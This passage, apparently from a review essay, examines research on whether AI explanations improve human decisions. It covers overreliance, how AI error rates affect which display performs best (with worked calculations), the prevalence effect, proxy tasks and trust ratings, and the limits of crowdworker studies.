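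Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) think the 2024 analysis was too pessimistic about explanations. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, they recorded whether participants in its 74 papers found out after each case if they had been right. With explanations and this feedback, the human–AI pair did better than the better partner alone by 0.30, but with explanations and no feedback, it did worse by 0.31.

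The abstract's claim that explanations help "only when humans can learn" goes further than the data. The 0.30 comes from 24 effects, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48, and none of the studies varied feedback within one experiment. Marusich's participants had both explanations and feedback and did not become more accurate. The idea is still plausible, since people need feedback to learn which explanations to believe.

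### How the share of wrong answers can pick the winner

Palod, Kim and Fernandes all tested people with an AI that was wrong half the time, and Cohen's AI was wrong on 40% of the problems. High error rates are practical because showing each participant 20 mistakes by an AI that is wrong 5% of the time would take 400 questions. But the error rate can also determine which display performs best.

Reader A, who sees only answers, accepts 75% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Reader B, who also sees explanations, accepts 95% and 90%. If *p* is the share of the AI's answers that are right, they judge these shares correctly:

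A: 0.75*p* + 0.40(1 − *p*)

B: 0.95*p* + 0.10(1 − *p*)

With an AI that is right 80% of the time, B wins by 78% to 68%. With half the answers wrong, A wins by 57.5% to 52.5%, although neither reader has changed. They draw level when B's advantage on right answers equals A's advantage on wrong ones:

0.20*p* = 0.30(1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.6

At that point both judge 61% correctly. A meta-analysis of accuracy would record an effect of zero, even though the explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers from 60% to 90%. A small pooled effect like Haag's therefore can't rule out a large effect on overreliance.

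The break-even point moves if mistakes differ in cost. Suppose accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Then

0.20*p* = 10 × 0.30(1 − *p*), so *p* ≈ 0.94

| AI right | A judges correctly | B judges correctly | Harm per 100 answers, A | Harm per 100 answers, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 57.5% | 52.5% | 312.5 | 452.5 |
| 60% | 61% | 61% | 255 | 363 |
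| 80% | 68% | 78% | 140 | 184 |
| 95% | 73.25% | 90.75% | 53.75 | 49.75 |

At 80%, B judges more answers correctly than A but does more harm. At 95%, B does slightly less harm than A, but someone who accepted every answer without reading it would do 50 units of harm, almost the same as B. Vaccaro and colleagues make a related point about radiology and bail decisions, where a person who prevents a few very harmful errors may be worth having even if the AI is more accurate on average.

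If a study reports separately how often users accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, designers can redo this calculation with their own AI's accuracy and their own costs. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs with signal detection theory, which also needs both rates.

### People look less carefully when errors are rare

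The calculation assumes that A and B behave the same however often the AI is wrong, which is probably false. Psychologists have long known that people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports this prevalence effect among people who label data. In one experiment, only 10% of the items were targets, and people missed more than half of those targets. Combining several people's judgements made the problem worse, because most of them made the same mistake.

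In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people searched images for a target letter while a simulated AI drew boxes around letters it identified as targets. As the AI became more accurate, people did better overall but more often accepted boxes around the wrong letter.

An experiment in which half the answers are wrong therefore probably overstates the share of errors people catch in daily use. Even if people catch a smaller share, fewer errors can get through when the AI makes fewer of them. If an AI is wrong 20% of the time and people catch 40% of its errors, they miss 12 errors in every 100 answers. If it is wrong 5% of the time and they catch only 10%, they miss 4.5.

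### Predicting the AI and rating it

The alien tasks used by Narayanan and Lage were what researchers call proxy tasks, because they tested comprehension as a stand-in for real decisions. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results from such tasks carry over to real decisions.

Two experiments used photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. In one, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted an AI's answer. In the other, people answered for themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's answer and an explanation. The explanation was either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised, and each person saw both kinds.

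| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust when predicting the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust when deciding for themselves (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Decided correctly when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decided correctly when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's decisions preferred the similar meals, while people who made the decisions themselves preferred the list, even though it left them worse at catching the AI's errors. Buçinca and colleagues think this is because predicting the AI requires studying its explanation, while people making a decision can skip it. When 11 other people made the decisions while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the similar meals, perhaps because talking made them pay more attention.

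This is good evidence against choosing an explanation by its ratings, but weaker evidence that performance on a proxy task misleads. People predicted the AI equally well with both explanations (64%), so the proxy task failed to detect a difference but did not favour the worse one.

People's reports of their own behaviour have the same weakness. In the fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the correlation between how much people said they relied on the AI and how often they used its explanations was only 0.26, so either measure would predict about 7% of the variation in the other. People who used the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance, and one wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

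Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies, mostly of older kinds of AI, and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, which means explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Sixty of the studies measured trust by questionnaire. The result doesn't show whether the extra trust was deserved.

Ratings are still the right measure of whether people feel overloaded. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review that includes 20 papers on explainability, cites two studies in which explanations increased trust or reliance. Cognitive load was also higher in one study, and people worked more slowly in the other.

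### Paid strangers, one session and no consequences

Many participants are crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for a small payment. In *AutoAnalysis*, crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants did, but the 2024 analysis found no significant difference between types of participant. Crowdworkers may also get different tasks, so it is unclear how much the type of participant matters.

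*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, found much less overreliance than most experiments in this literature. When a team started with the right answer, the AI misled it 1.7% of the time. That figure excludes questions the team initially got wrong, so it can't be compared with the share of all wrong answers that people accept. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team didn't follow correct advice 64.5% of the time.

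People may also agree with an AI because nothing depends on the answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments with an AI that was usually wrong. People who received its advice almost stopped saying they didn't know. When nothing was at stake, they answered more questions than people without the AI but got fewer right. Rewarding accuracy made them rely on the AI less and overrule it more often. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a face-matching study, suggests that people agree with an AI more in experiments because their mistakes have no consequences.

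People may not always be more careful in daily life. Someone who has used an assistant successfully for a year, or who is tired and has 40 cases left, could easily be less careful than a volunteer with ten questions. The typical study in Berger's analysis had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback, so it could not detect people becoming more or less careful over time.

Long use of AI may change what people can do without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a study of colonoscopies, in which doctors look for growths that can become cancerous. After AI became routine, the share of patients in whom doctors found such growths without its help fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

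Trials in ordinary clinical work exist, but they don't test how much explanation to show. In the Swedish breast-screening trial that Sánchez also reviews, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. The trial compared AI support with standard reading, so it can't show whether the radiologists needed more or less explanation.

### Explanations that people had to read

Most experiments show participants the explanation automatically, but ordinary users may have to open a panel to see it. If reading an explanation raised accuracy by 6 percentage points, and one user in ten opened the panel and read it, the average gain across all users would be 0.6 points. Any average harm would shrink by the same proportion. These estimates are rough because people who open the panel are probably more doubtful or more interested than those who don't.

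Studies that force participants to see a reasoning trace are useful for measuring how reading it affects them. They can't show whether a company should display the trace to every user, because people who don't read it might still be impressed by its length.

### Newer models make different mistakes

Several experiments gave people clues about which answers were wrong, such as explanations that contradicted themselves or, in Si's study, GPT-3.5's weak arguments for the wrong side. Newer models may not provide these clues, so people could find a stronger model's remaining errors harder to spot, as Zhu's results with AI readers also suggest. But newer models could also make checking easier, for example by attaching a reliable source to each step.

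The broad pattern in the two analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues has held from older AI to generative AI. But *AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so many of its results probably come from models that companies have since replaced.

### Which results should carry over

The best-supported finding seems to be that people often prefer explanations that don't help them. It has appeared in studies of meals, beer reviews and credit decisions, and it doesn't depend on how often the AI is wrong. The small average gain in accuracy is fairly well supported for the older kinds of explanation that Haag pooled, at least when people choose between fixed options. There is much less evidence about reasoning traces.

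Explanations can also increase overreliance when the AI is right more than half the time. Bansal, Khanna and Irons all found that people accepted more wrong answers when they saw explanations, with AIs that were right about 70% to 84% of the time. Alufaisan found no such increase, and how often people over-rely will depend on the users and the AI.

Rankings of displays by overall accuracy are the least likely to carry over to a more accurate AI. A warning or counterargument that makes people more suspicious has an advantage when half the AI's answers are wrong, but may lose it when fewer are. In Fernandes's experiment, people scored lower with full traces. With a more accurate AI, that loss should shrink or reverse if the traces persuaded people to accept wrong answers, but grow if they confused people into rejecting right ones.
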